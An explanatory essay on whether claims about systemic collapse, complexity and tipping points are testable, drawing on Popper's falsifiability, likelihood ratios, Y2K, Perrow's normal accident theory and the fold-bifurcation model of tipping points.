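# Whether claims about complexity, tipping points and systemic collapse can be tested

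## What systemic risk means, and what it takes to test a claim about it

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working because trouble in some of its parts spreads to the rest. The standard example comes from banking, where one bank's failure can ruin the banks that lent to it. Ecologists, engineers and historians have similar worries about lakes, power grids and empires, and more recently people have begun to worry about the internet. People who warn of such a collapse often argue that the system is complex, with many connected parts that react to one another and perhaps a threshold that nobody has located. Critics answer that this argument fits any outcome, so we learn nothing from it. Much of the disagreement depends on how the warning is worded.

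The÷claim about a computer network that "the system is fragile and will break one day" rules out almost nothing that anyone could observe. If the network runs without a fault for ten years, it could still break in the eleventh or any later year. "Break" is also undefined, so a defender could count one bad afternoon. A more testable claim is that "more than 30% of the network will be down for at least 48 hours before January 1, 2030." It is false if that date arrives without an outage that wide and that long. The claim may well be false, and anyone with the outage records could find out.

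### Complexity, feedback, thresholds and collapse

A system is complex when its parts interact in ways that prevent anyone from working out the behavior of the whole by studying each part separately. A jet engine is complicated rather than complex. It has thousands of parts, but each does a known job, and engineers can largely predict how the engine will behave from its drawings. A stock market is complex because traders watch each other, so even a full description of each trader alone would not explain a panic.

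Feedback means that the present state of a system affects how that state changes next. It can amplify a change, as when savers withdraw their money because other savers are withdrawing theirs, or damp it, as when a high price draws in new sellers and the price falls. A threshold is a level of pressure past which the system's response changes sharply. A tipping point is a threshold past which the system's own feedback moves it to a different state, and easing the pressure slightly does not bring it back. Mathematicians have a standard model of this, which makes its own predictions. None of these properties makes a system dangerous by itself, since a thermostat has feedback and a light switch has a threshold.

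"Collapse" is the vaguest of these terms. "The payment system collapses" could mean that card terminals fail in one country for an afternoon, or that people everywhere can pay only in cash for a year. A usable definition specifies which function the system loses, how much of the system loses it, and for how long.

Terms and definitions vary widely in research on the worst outcomes. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched a database of scholarly works for "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents. They report that a global catastrophic risk is commonly defined as the risk that a significant fraction of all humans die, or that well-being falls significantly across the world. An existential risk is commonly defined as the risk of human extinction or of something about as bad, such as a permanent global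 collapse or a long-lasting global dictatorship. These definitions don't specify what counts as "significant", though some writers set the threshold at the death of a tenth of humanity. Other researchers study global risk in terms of tipping points, critical transitions, systemic risk or "polycrisis", meaning several crises that worsen one another. The vocabulary is so loose that after sorting the documents into groups with software, Jehn and colleagues had to discard eight groups because the texts were about something else, such as a threat to a person with an illness.

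Jehn and colleagues also describe a change in the field. Early work took one hazard at a time, such as nuclear war or dangerous AI. Critics of that approach split risk into the hazard itself, exposure to it, the vulnerability of whatever it hits, and the response. A claim about systemic risk is mostly about vulnerability, or what the system does if something goes wrong. That condition matters for testing, because a decade without collapse may mean that the network is sturdy, or only that no serious shock arrived.

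### Falsifiability and its two difficulties

The best-known account of testing comes from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994), who used falsifiability to separate science from everything else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, for Popper, a scientific theory entails predictions that future observations might show to be false. His favorite example was Arthur Eddington's observation of the solar eclipse of 1919. Einstein's general relativity and Newton's mechanics predicted different shifts in the light of distant stars as it passes the sun, so at least one had to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* also quotes his requirement that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand".

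This explains the problem with the claim that something "will break one day". No search can refute the statement that unicorns exist, because the searcher may have looked in the wrong place. The prediction of a break on some unspecified day has the same logical form, with days instead of places, so no number of calm years could refute it, although one great outage would prove it right.

Falsifiability has two standard difficulties, both acute for forecasts of collapse. The first, pointed out by the physicist Pierre Duhem, is that a theory seldom predicts anything by itself. It needs auxiliary assumptions, and when a prediction fails, the error may be in those assumptions rather than the theory. If Mercury is not where relativity predicts, the theory may be wrong, the telescope may be faulty, or someone may have misread the dial. To predict an outage before 2030 from the claim that a network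 is fragile, a forecaster must make assumptions about how often large hubs fail, how many attacks will come, how much spare capacity the operators will add, and who keeps the records. If no outage occurs by then, she can give up any one of these assumptions and still maintain that the network is fragile.

Popper accepted such repairs if they led to new predictions that could also fail. In his example, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, early 19th-century astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's laws seemed to require. They kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, calculated where it must be, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasted these astronomers with the Marxists of his day, who, by his account, blamed the survival of capitalism on counter-revolutionaries without specifying which actions they meant or what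 anyone should expect to see next. The same test applies to a forecaster who explains why a predicted collapse didn't happen. "The operators installed better routers in 2028" is an acceptable explanation if she also predicts that networks without those routers will fail, and roughly how often.

The other difficulty is that observations cannot logically contradict a claim about probability. If the forecaster gives the 48-hour outage a 30% chance, her forecast is consistent with the outage happening or not happening. More data help, but do not remove this difficulty. A fair coin lands heads twenty times in a row about once in a million sets of twenty tosses, so twenty heads do not contradict the claim that the coin is fair. Popper saw that this threatened his own criterion, so he proposed a methodological rule that scientists treat sufficiently improbable events as ruled out, with the threshold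 left for them to choose.

The choice hardly matters for coins, because anyone can keep tossing them, but collapses are rare. When a forecaster with accurate percentages gives events a 30% chance, they fail to happen seven times in ten, so one failed forecast is little evidence against the percentage. Twenty independent 30% forecasts that all failed would be much stronger evidence, because accurate percentages would produce that result only about once in 1,250 such sets. Methods for scoring forecasts rely on repeated forecasts like these, which a single dramatic warning doesn't provide.

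### The likelihood ratio

Both difficulties become more manageable if the question is comparative. Popper's approach, as Lutz (2025), in *Intelligent Design, Testability, and Heuristics*, describes it, looks at what observations do to a theory. Lutz thinks it better to look at what the theory does to observations, an approach that he credits to the philosophers A. J. Ayer and Elliott Sober. Sober adds that a test needs at least one competitor. The measure that fits this idea is the likelihood ratio: the probability of an observation if one claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. In symbols, for an observation E and two claims A and B,

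likelihood ratio = P(E given A) / P(E given B).

A ratio above 1 favors A, a ratio below 1 favors B, and a ratio of exactly 1 favors neither.

Suppose two engineers disagree about the network. One thinks that when a large hub fails, the failure spreads beyond its region 60% of the time, while the other thinks it does so 10% of the time. Both know the hardware is old and put the chance of at least one hub failing this year at 80%. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies generally.

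| Observation | Probability if failures spread easily | Probability if they rarely spread | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one hub fails this year | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| A failed hub takes other regions down | 60% | 10% | 6 |
| A failed hub affects only its own region | 40% | 90% | 0.44 |

People often misread the top row by citing a hub's failure as proof of fragility. Both engineers equally expected a hub to go down, so that event can't help decide between them. Sober made the same point about the vertebrate eye, in a passage quoted in The Panda's Thumb's *Elliott Sober* (2007). The fact that vertebrates have eyes can't help decide between the claim that an intelligent designer made the eye and the claim that chance did, because both claims entail it. The two sides have to find an observation that they predict differently.

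The other rows also provide some evidence, though perhaps less than one would hope. Suppose three hubs fail, and one failure spreads while two stay local. If the cases are independent, the ratios multiply to 6 × 0.44 × 0.44, or about 1.2, which barely favors the first engineer. Five local failures in a row would favor the second engineer by about 58 to 1.

The ratio alone also doesn't show how probable a claim is, because that depends on how probable it seemed before the test. Suppose someone thought there was a 10% chance that failures spread easily through the network, and then saw the first hub's failure spread. They should raise their estimate to 40%. Someone who started at 0.1% should raise theirs to about 0.6%. The two still disagree about how likely the claim is, but they agree on how strongly the evidence supports it, and a single test often can't achieve more than that.

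By this standard, a claim is testable when it makes some possible observation clearly less probable than a named rival claim does. "Clearly" is a matter of degree. If each observation favors one claim over the other by a ratio of only 1.1, it takes more than thirty independent observations to reach 20 to 1, and a system that seldom fails will not produce that many. Someone who says only that the network is "fragile" cannot fill in any row of the table, because the word doesn't specify any probabilities.

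The comparison does not remove Duhem's problem, because the probabilities in the table also rest on auxiliary assumptions. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I*, objected that Sober's restrictions on such assumptions are partly redundant, partly unjustified and, above all, too weak. The same worry applies to forecasts, because someone who can choose assumptions freely can make almost any claim look testable. To limit this, the two sides can write down their assumptions and probabilities before the observation comes in, and share as many assumptions as their disagreement allows. If both engineers rely on the same outage records, an error in the records affects both forecasts, so it can't excuse only one of them.

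### Four faults that people run together

Critics call a warning "untestable" for at least four different reasons, and the remedies differ.

The claim "the network is fragile" is vague because two careful people with complete records could still disagree about whether it had come true. The claimant can fix this by defining "fragile" in advance, which means giving up only the freedom to choose a definition afterwards.

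A claim without a date can still be precise about the event it predicts. "At some point more than 30% of the network will be down for 48 hours" makes clear what would count, but not how long to wait before deciding the claim was wrong. Either a deadline or a rate solves this problem. If one side puts the chance of such an outage at 5% a year and the other at 0.1%, every year without one counts a little against the higher figure. This evidence accumulates slowly, favoring the lower figure by less than 3 to 1 after twenty years without an outage and reaching 20 to 1 after about sixty.

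People can test some claims only when it is too late to prevent the harm they predict. "If a single company ever carries 70% of the traffic, its next failure will bring down the whole internet for good" is specific enough to test, but the observation that would best distinguish it from rival claims is the disaster itself. If the predicted disaster is human extinction, nobody would be left to observe it. This is more a problem with the claim's usefulness than with its logic. Sometimes the claimant can fix it by deriving a milder prediction that should show up earlier, in a smaller network or a near miss. But some mechanisms would give no early sign, so failing to offer an earlier test is not in itself evidence of bad faith.

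The most serious fault in a claim is that it fits every possible outcome. Popper found this fault in psychoanalysis. In his example, recounted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another jumps in to save a drowning child. Freud's theory could explain the first act by repression and the second by sublimation, so neither could count against it. Adding a date to such a claim does not help. "By 2030 the strain in the network will have shown itself, either in a great outage or in a deceptive calm" still rules out nothing. The claimant has to give up one of the two outcomes, or at least say which is less likely.

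### Why untestable does not mean false

An untestable claim can still be true, because testability concerns only how a claim relates to possible evidence. Suppose one person claims that the number of fish in Lake Geneva at noon on March 1, 1650 was even, and another claims it was odd. One of those two claims must be true, but nobody will ever test either. Popper did not treat unfalsifiable claims as meaningless, and he allowed that they can become testable. His example was Copernicus's sun-centered universe, which yielded no prediction that could have refuted it until later astronomers worked out ways to test it. Lutz likewise allows that an untestable claim can give researchers a framework for developing a testable theory. A vague worry about a network may lead somebody to measure how its failures spread.

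An untestable claim has no support from observation, however often events seem to agree with it. A modest suspicion that the network is in danger can still be reasonable, but near-certainty is much harder to justify. Anyone who is very confident in an untestable claim needs to explain what, other than observation, that confidence is based on.

How easily a claim can be tested also depends on the rival claim it is tested against. Take the claim that bank failures spread from bank to bank through loans. It is easy to test against the claim that banks fail independently of one another, by counting failures and checking whether they cluster in time. Clustering would be strong evidence against independence, but it would also be expected if the same recession hit all the banks, so it does little or nothing to separate that explanation from spreading through loans. To tell these two apart, an investigator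 would need lending records to compare banks that the recession hit equally hard and see whether those that had lent to a failed bank failed more often than those that had not.

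## How an appeal to complexity comes to fit every outcome

In an appeal to complexity, someone infers danger from a system's many interacting parts without giving a specific model of them. An example is "The banks are so interconnected that a crisis is bound to come." This claim may be true, and it sounds like an explanation.

### A word in place of a model

A well-known criticism of explanations like this concerns the word "emergence", which people use for large-scale behavior that arises from the interaction of many small parts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of AI, objected in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007) that this description, taken literally, fits everything larger than a quark. Calling a market crash "an emergent phenomenon" therefore gives almost no information about it. Yudkowsky suggested deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with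 "magical", and checking whether you expect anything different to happen. In his view, "intelligence is an emergent phenomenon" fails this test, because people feel that they have learned something but can make no new prediction.

He had no objection to saying "X emerges from Y" when Y is a specific model that others can judge on its merits, as when physicists derive chemistry from the interactions between atoms. A bank run can be modeled this way too. Suppose each depositor withdraws her money once she sees more than 10% of the others do so. If a rumor frightens 5% of depositors into withdrawing, the rest stay, but if it frightens 12%, everyone withdraws. Bank records might show that this model is wrong, but they couldn't refute the bare claim that a bank run is an emergent phenomenon.

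Several people on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, defended the word "emergent". In *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, DragonGod argued that calling something emergent does rule something out. If consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, then no single neuron is conscious to any degree, and finding a conscious neuron would refute the claim. DragonGod compared "emergent" to "recursive", which describes a procedure that calls itself. Telling a programmer that a sorting method is recursive isn't enough for her to write it, but it gives her a better idea of where to look.

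A commenter replied that, by this definition, weighing more than a kilogram is an emergent property of the brain, since no neuron weighs that much, yet hardly anyone uses "emergent" that way. Stricter definitions exclude such trivial cases by requiring "radical novelty" or a difference in kind, but those phrases are as unclear as the original. Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky's 2009 reply to an earlier critic, in which he wrote that people kept telling him the word had a useful meaning, and "it's a different meaning every time".

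*Emergence Spirals* (2025), a post from the blog Non-Zero-Sum Games, tried to settle on one meaning of "emergence". It reserves the word for a cycle in which friction disturbs a stable system, the system finds a new balance, and something further builds on that balance. The heat and noise of traffic don't qualify, but the road network does, because food distribution and commerce grew up on it. When readers asked what "complex" meant, the author offered "intricately ordered", which is hardly easier to measure. One reader also objected that giving a new concept an old name doesn't answer criticism of the old concept. That reader had searched for "the power of emergence" and quickly found an interview in which a man who had written a popular book on emergence called it "something magical", though others thought he was speaking figuratively.

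Yudkowsky did overstate his case. Calling a danger emergent can at least rule out the claim that checking each part separately would reveal it. A bank supervisor who believed the danger was emergent would examine the loans between banks as well as each bank's own accounts. But she would still have no idea how likely a crisis was, how large it would be or when it might come, which a warning of collapse should include.

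### When a model resembles everything

A model also has to be checked against the system it is supposed to describe. *From Complexity to Perplexity* (Horgan, 1995) reported on the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico where some scientists hoped to find a single theory of economies, immune systems and computer networks. The biologist John Maynard Smith called one branch of the work "basically a fact-free science". Jack Cowan, a mathematical biologist and co-founder of the institute, complained of a "reminiscence syndrome", in which researchers run a simulation, notice that the result looks like something in nature, and at once treat the simulation as a decent model of it.

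The researchers also disagreed about what complexity was. The physicist Seth Lloyd had collected at least 31 definitions, and more than 40 by the time of Horgan's later column *Can Engineers and Scientists Ever Master "Complexity"?*. One of the 31 defines an object's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By that measure, random typing by monkeys is more complex than James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. A warning that a system has become "too complex" could mean very different things depending on the definition.

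The physicist Per Bak had the leading candidate for a general theory. In his model, grains fall one by one on a sandpile until it reaches a critical state, in which avalanches of all sizes occur. Their sizes follow a power law, meaning that each doubling of size makes an avalanche rarer by the same factor. Bak saw power laws in earthquakes, stock prices and the extinction of species, and concluded that "there must be a theory here". Horgan answered that bell curves describe both intelligence scores and the apparent brightness of galaxies, yet few scientists would look for a common cause. James Crutchfield, a researcher at the institute, said that a useful theory needs mechanisms as well as statistics. If several mechanisms produce power laws, finding a power law in the sizes of market crashes does little to show which mechanism produced it.

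Still, Bak's model made a testable prediction. Sidney Nagel and others at the University of Chicago watched a real sandpile and found that it tended to alternate between standing still and collapsing in large avalanches, rather than following a power law. Bak replied that other experiments had confirmed his model. This is an ordinary scientific dispute, and several of the sharpest critics Horgan quotes belonged to the institute. His article is therefore better evidence against the publicity than against the research.

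Horgan also relied on an argument by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and her colleagues that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, because our knowledge of such systems is always partial. That is correct if verifying means proving true, but it is equally correct of weather models, which forecasters check against the weather every day. Little (2017), in *Complexity and contingency*, gives a more useful caution, that the output of a complexity model, however surprising, only follows from the model's premises. A simulated collapse therefore shows that certain conditions would be enough to cause one. Finding out whether a real bank or power grid meets those conditions requires measurement.

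### How a warning escapes refutation

A warning usually becomes impossible to refute because people keep adjusting it to fit events, and few of them intend that result. Each adjustment looks reasonable by itself.

One adjustment is to treat calm as a sign of hidden strain. *Operator Training*, an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, likens an industrial plant to a pile of rice that slides when one more grain lands on it. According to the article, an audit of the Texas City refinery or the Three Mile Island nuclear plant just before their accidents would have found things to improve, but "no clear signal that catastrophe was imminent". The article's advice to build slack into plants may well be sound. But if a plant on the verge of disaster looks just like a safe one, its quiet appearance is not evidence of either condition. Someone could easily go further and call the quiet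 itself ominous. Sometimes it is, as when foresters put out every small fire and dead wood accumulates, but in that case someone can check for the hidden strain by weighing the dead wood.

People also read a crash as proof that the system was fragile all along. The abstract of *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes the message of Perrow's book as compelling as ever, since accidents and catastrophes had continued for three decades. Accidents would have continued even if the book were wrong, because pumps break and people make mistakes in simple systems too. Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr (2011), in *The Complexity of Failure*, propose to see failures as "an emergent property of complexity". They have a good reason, since investigators are too quick to blame one broken part or one careless person. But if every failure fits that description, no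 failure can count as evidence against it.

Calm and trouble cannot both be evidence that a system is fragile. Suppose a sturdy network has a 40% chance of a visible outage this year and a 60% chance of none. An outage is evidence of fragility only if a fragile network has more than a 40% chance of one. A year without an outage is evidence of fragility only if a fragile network has more than a 60% chance of none. Both conditions cannot hold, because the fragile network's two chances would add up to more than 100%.

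It is even easier to leave the date open, particularly with a word like "inevitable". An accident with a 1-in-20 chance each year is inevitable in the sense that it will happen if the system runs for long enough, but so is one with a 1-in-10,000 chance each year. The first is more likely than not to have happened after about 14 years, and the second after about 6,900. An operator deciding whether to close a plant needs to know which case she is in, and she can't learn that from the word "inevitable".

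A threshold can also move. In the early days of complexity research, Christopher Langton and Norman Packard ran experiments with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They concluded that a system's ability to process information peaks in a narrow zone between order and randomness, "the edge of chaos". Crutchfield and his colleague Melanie Mitchell ran their own experiments, which did not support this conclusion. Mitchell told Horgan that proponents answered such criticism by changing their definition, so that the edge of chaos became "a moving target". The same thing happens easily with warnings. If someone says a country cannot survive a certain level of debt, and the country passes it without trouble, he can always say the real limit is a little higher.

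After a crash, it is usually easy to find something that could have triggered it, because there is bad news on most days. US share prices fell by more than a fifth on October 19, 1987, and commentators have since blamed computerized selling, a disappointing trade figure, rising interest rates and a tax proposal in Congress. All of these existed, but to show that a bad trade figure can bring down a market, an investigator would have to count how often equally bad figures arrived and nothing much happened. Bak's sandpile model at least does not explain the size of an avalanche by the grain that set it off, since at the critical state that grain may be no different from one that moves a few of its neighbors.

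Finally, the disaster may not come, and those who warned of it may take credit for preventing it. This is the hardest case to judge, because warnings sometimes do prevent disasters.

### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

When people prevent a disaster, it looks afterwards as if there had been nothing to prevent, which is often called the preparedness paradox. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook (1998) similarly attributes failure-free daily operation to people who keep the system within tolerable limits. If he is right, a hospital's good record is evidence of its staff's effort, but little evidence of whether the hospital would be safe without it. Researchers can test this by comparing well-staffed shifts with short-staffed ones.

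The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, is the standard example. To save memory, programmers had for decades stored only the last two digits of the year, so many programs would treat "00" as 1900. Some people feared miscalculated bills and payrolls. Others argued that computers were by then so interconnected that the errors would spread and shut down power grids, banks and air traffic. Governments and companies repaired their systems, at a commonly estimated cost of several hundred billion dollars worldwide. On January 1, 2000, very few important systems failed.

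Some concluded that the Y2K repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been greatly exaggerated. Both sides would expect few problems at a bank that had repaired everything, so the lack of problems there can't help decide between them. They should disagree about organizations that skipped the repairs, which should have had serious failures if only the repairs prevented a disaster. Press reports at the time described Italy, Russia and South Korea as having started late or spent little, but these countries also had few serious failures.

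That counts against the more extreme warnings, but less than it might seem. Less prepared countries may have depended less on computers. They also used software and equipment that foreign manufacturers had already fixed. Some organizations could wait for a program to fail and correct it the next morning. A better comparison would look at organizations with similar equipment, only some of which had repaired it, and examine what failed and how long recovery took.

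Engineers could also test a system more directly before the date, by setting the clock on a copy to the last minutes of 1999 and watching what happened. If the copy failed, the owner had good evidence that the repair was needed. But such a test examines one system at a time, so it supports the claim that particular programs would go wrong much better than the claim that their errors would spread through the economy. The people who fixed payroll software may have been right that it needed repair, even if those who predicted the end of electricity were wrong.

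Y2K was unusually easy to test because it had a known fault and a known date, so people could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. A warning that society is becoming too interconnected can't be tested that way. Someone who gives that warning and then takes credit for every year without a collapse would have to name the precautions people took because of it, and point to places that didn't take them.

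### Perrow's normal accidents

The most thorough academic dispute over an appeal to complexity concerns the sociologist Charles Perrow. He advised the presidential commission that investigated the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a small local fault and the operators' mistaken picture of the plant quickly led to a serious crisis. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that some technologies will have such accidents whatever their managers do. He called these accidents "normal" because they inevitably result from how the system is built, as Psych Safety's summary of the book, also titled *Normal Accidents*, explains, and not because they are frequent.

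Perrow's theory has two variables. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can readily see. Tight coupling means there is no slack, so a disturbance passes from one part to the next before anyone can step in. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from the US government's health care research agency, says that many health care organizations are complex in this sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled, because many of their processes must finish within a certain time once started.

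Perrow arranged whole industries by these two variables and expected normal accidents where both were high. The placements below include the dam and the university, two examples from his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*.

| | Mostly predictable interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams | Nuclear power plants, aircraft, nuclear weapons |
| Loose coupling | Most manufacturing | Universities |

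He also argued that backups can add risk. Engineers usually protect a system by duplicating its important parts, but each duplicate adds connections that can fail in unexpected ways, and having backups makes people bolder. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree with him on this point and cite the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose joints had a second rubber seal in case the first failed. Confidence in the second seal contributed to the decision to launch in cold weather, and both seals failed together. But Leveson and colleagues deny that the risks of backups make accidents inevitable, because engineers can make a system safer in other ways, such as removing the hazard altogether, and some of these make the system simpler.

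The best-known attack on the theory, *The limits of normal accident theory* by the sociologist Andrew Hopkins (1999), argues that it covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects, that attempts to extend it really replace it, and that it is of little use for policy. Hopkins objected that Perrow had given no criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. Without them, two analysts can classify the same refinery differently. *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) disputes the theory's central example.

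A theory can be too vague to test in most cases and still be wrong about the clear ones, and Leveson and colleagues argue that this is true of Perrow's. He placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most dangerous systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and commercial flying is very safe. Mining, which is relatively low on his chart, has historically been very dangerous.

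They also list oil refineries and chemical plants as dangerous kinds of manufacturing, a category Perrow had put in the safest box. That example is doubtful, since *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), a rejoinder to a later commentary by Perrow, mentions that he analyzed normal accidents in the chemical industry himself. The mining example is weak for a different reason. Perrow made predictions only about accidents that arise from unforeseen interactions, and a falling rock that kills a miner is not one of these. Bourrier (2011) notes that Perrow was very restrictive about which accidents his theory covered. This protects the theory from many apparent counterexamples, but it also leaves few accidents to test it on, and someone has to decide after each accident whether the system's designers could have foreseen it.

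Perrow admits a more serious problem in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote. He may have judged how complex and tightly coupled a system was partly from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If air traffic control has few accidents, then it "must" be loosely coupled, and the analyst looks for evidence of that. To the extent that this happened, the chart's agreement with the accident record is no evidence for the theory, because Perrow used the record to draw the chart. He rightly recommended defining the concepts more rigorously and applying them to systems he hadn't examined.

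Perrow's opponents, a group of researchers who studied "high reliability organizations," also classified systems without a careful definition. They pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control as complex, tightly coupled systems with excellent safety records. According to Leveson and colleagues, these systems aren't tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far apart so that a controller has time to correct a mistake. Without careful definitions, each side could explain the other's examples. Leveson and colleagues find nothing in either theory that would settle whether a plane crash supports Perrow or the long decline in crashes supports his opponents.

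According to the rejoinder, Perrow insisted in his 2009 commentary that normal accidents come from the characteristics of the system and are inevitable even if an organization follows every high-reliability practice. That only restates the claim in dispute. Silvast and Kelman (2013), who also defend the theory, concede in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that it does not appear to be. No accident-free record can rule out a future accident, and an analyst can often draw the boundaries of "the system" so that a normal accident either did or did not occur. If one airline's booking software fails, for example, that is a disaster for the airline but a minor fault in air travel as a whole. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because, even if it is a truism, society does not act as though it were true. That is a fair reason to remind engineers to be humble, but it does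 not help a government decide which plants to build.

A better defense is to measure complexity and coupling and test whether they predict accidents. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reported "very few tests" since the book appeared. Frederick Wolf made the most direct attempt. According to *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005), Wolf treated a refinery as a network of processing units, pipes and connection points, and estimated the maximum number of states the network could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), Wolf examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. He treated the resources available to a refinery as a factor in its coupling,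 and found a statistically significant relationship between those resources and reliability.

"Validated" is a strong word for this evidence. A refinery with more units and pipes scores higher on Wolf's index, but it also has more places where something can leak, so one would expect more leaks there even if each pipe failed independently. Perrow's theory and this simpler explanation predict the same result unless the refineries being compared are of similar size. Wolf's index also applies only to refineries.

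Sammarco built a more general measure and tested it with 32 people who operated a simulated lighting control system. Of his 15 measures of complexity, 5 were correlated with how predictable, observable and usable people found the system, and the more complex version did worse on all three. This supports the part of Perrow's mechanism in which operators lose track of what the system is doing. But nobody in the experiment had an accident, and confusion about a lighting panel is very different from a reactor emergency.

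These tests suggest that the theory makes two claims. The first, that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, is compatible with any safety record. The second, that among plants of similar size and hazard the more complex and tightly coupled ones will have more accidents, could turn out to be false, and there is modest evidence for it so far. Leveson and colleagues would classify systems by their actual design instead of their industry, which would make the second claim easier to test, since two nuclear plants can differ greatly in complexity. Many people who cite Perrow seem to want to say that accidents are inevitable and to support this with the evidence for the second claim.

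### Sceptics can make the same mistake

People also appeal to complexity when they say, "The system is too complex for anyone to predict, so there is no need to worry." They infer safety from the absence of a model, just as those who gave the warning inferred danger.

Uncertainty does not make a risk small. If a system's chance of collapse this year seems equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, the reasonable estimate is the average, about 5%, which most people would consider high for a banking system. More research might lower the estimate to 0.1%, but the sceptic can't assume that result in advance. Horgan, who had mocked the grander claims about complexity, argued that unpredictability should make engineers more cautious. He pointed out that the financial crisis of 2008 had surprised leading financiers who had the best computer models money could buy.

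Sceptics can also interpret every outcome as support for their view. The political scientist Scott Sagan collected near misses in the handling of nuclear weapons. Leveson and colleagues observe that one can read his collection as evidence of how lucky we have been or of how well defended the system is, since none of the incidents ended in a detonation. A sceptic who takes the second view will be reassured by a decade without near misses, and also by a decade full of them, because the safeguards held each time. She needs to say beforehand how many near misses, or how many safeguards failing in one incident, would change her mind.

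## How the standard tipping-point model works, and what it rules out

The standard mathematical model of a tipping point is the fold bifurcation, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. Most of its predictions follow from one short equation.

### Two balance points that meet

Let x describe the state of a system, such as the amount of fish in a lake compared with some reference level, so that x can be negative. Let m stand for outside conditions, with a lower m meaning worse conditions. The model is

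dx/dt = m − x²

where dx/dt is the speed at which x changes. When the right side is positive x rises, when it is negative x falls, and when it is zero x stays where it is.

Suppose m is 1. The right side is then zero at two balance points, x = 1 and x = −1. If a disturbance lifts x from 1 to 1.1, the speed becomes 1 − 1.21 = −0.21, so x falls back. If a disturbance lowers x to 0.9, the speed becomes +0.19 and x climbs back. The state at 1 is therefore stable. The state at −1 is unstable because x moves away from it after any disturbance. From −0.9 it climbs all the way to 1, and from −1.1 it falls faster and faster. The system therefore returns to the stable state only if x starts above −1.

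In general, the stable state is at √m and the unstable one is at −√m. As conditions worsen, m falls and the two states move closer together, from 0.5 and −0.5 when m is 0.25 to 0.2 and −0.2 when m is 0.04. They meet at m = 0. Below that, m − x² is negative for every x, so x falls wherever it starts. Someone watching only the conditions would see the drop in m from 0.01 to −0.01, which causes the collapse, as no larger than the fifty or so steps before it.

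The system also becomes easier to tip well before that. The largest single downward push it can survive equals the gap between the two states, 2√m, which shrinks from 2 to 0.4 as m falls from 1 to 0.04.

### Why the way back is longer

In this equation a collapsing x falls forever, whereas a real system usually settles somewhere else. A slightly longer equation adds a second stable state:

dx/dt = c + 3x − x³

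Here c stands for the conditions. The balance points are the values of x for which c = x³ − 3x, and they form an S-shaped curve when plotted against c. The upper and lower branches are stable, and the middle one is unstable. When c is between −2 and 2, the system has two stable states under the same conditions, a property called bistability, and its history determines which one it is in. The table follows a system as c slowly falls from 3 to −3 and then slowly rises again.

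| Conditions (c) | State while c is falling | State while c is rising |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 1.9 | 1.99 | −1.18 |
| 0 | 1.73 | −1.73 |
| −1.9 | 1.18 | −1.99 |
| −3 | −2.10 | −2.10 |

As c falls, x declines gently until c reaches −2, where the upper branch ends and x drops from 1 to −2. Restoring c to −1.9, or even to 0, doesn't bring x back. The system stays on the lower branch until c passes +2, when it jumps back up. This is called hysteresis, and it means that undoing the shift requires a much larger change in c than the one that caused it.

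A commonly cited example is the cod of the Northwest Atlantic, which collapsed in the 1990s. According to *Early warning signals of recovery in complex systems*, a fishing moratorium has lasted 30 years with few signs of recovery, and researchers think that hysteresis may be the reason. The lack of recovery is weak evidence of hysteresis by itself, since a stock could also fail to recover because it grows slowly or because the water it lives in has changed since the collapse.

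Near the upper threshold, the longer equation reduces to the shorter one. Writing x as 1 + d, where d is small, gives a speed of (c + 2) − 3d² − d³. The d³ term is negligible, and the rest is the fold equation in different units. Something similar happens in almost any smooth model in which a stable state meets an unstable one, because at the threshold the curve of speed against state just touches zero at a peak or a trough, where a smooth curve normally looks like a parabola. This is why mathematicians call the fold generic, and why the same equation appears in work on fisheries, lakes and ice sheets.

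### Why recovery slows down

The fold model also predicts how a system behaves before it tips. Write x as √m + u, where u is a small distance from the stable state. Then

du/dt = m − (√m + u)² = −2√m × u − u².

When u is small, u² is much smaller, so we can drop it. That leaves du/dt = −ru, where r = 2√m is the recovery rate. After a time t, a fraction exp(−rt) of the disturbance remains. As m approaches zero, so does r, and the system takes longer and longer to recover, which is called critical slowing down.

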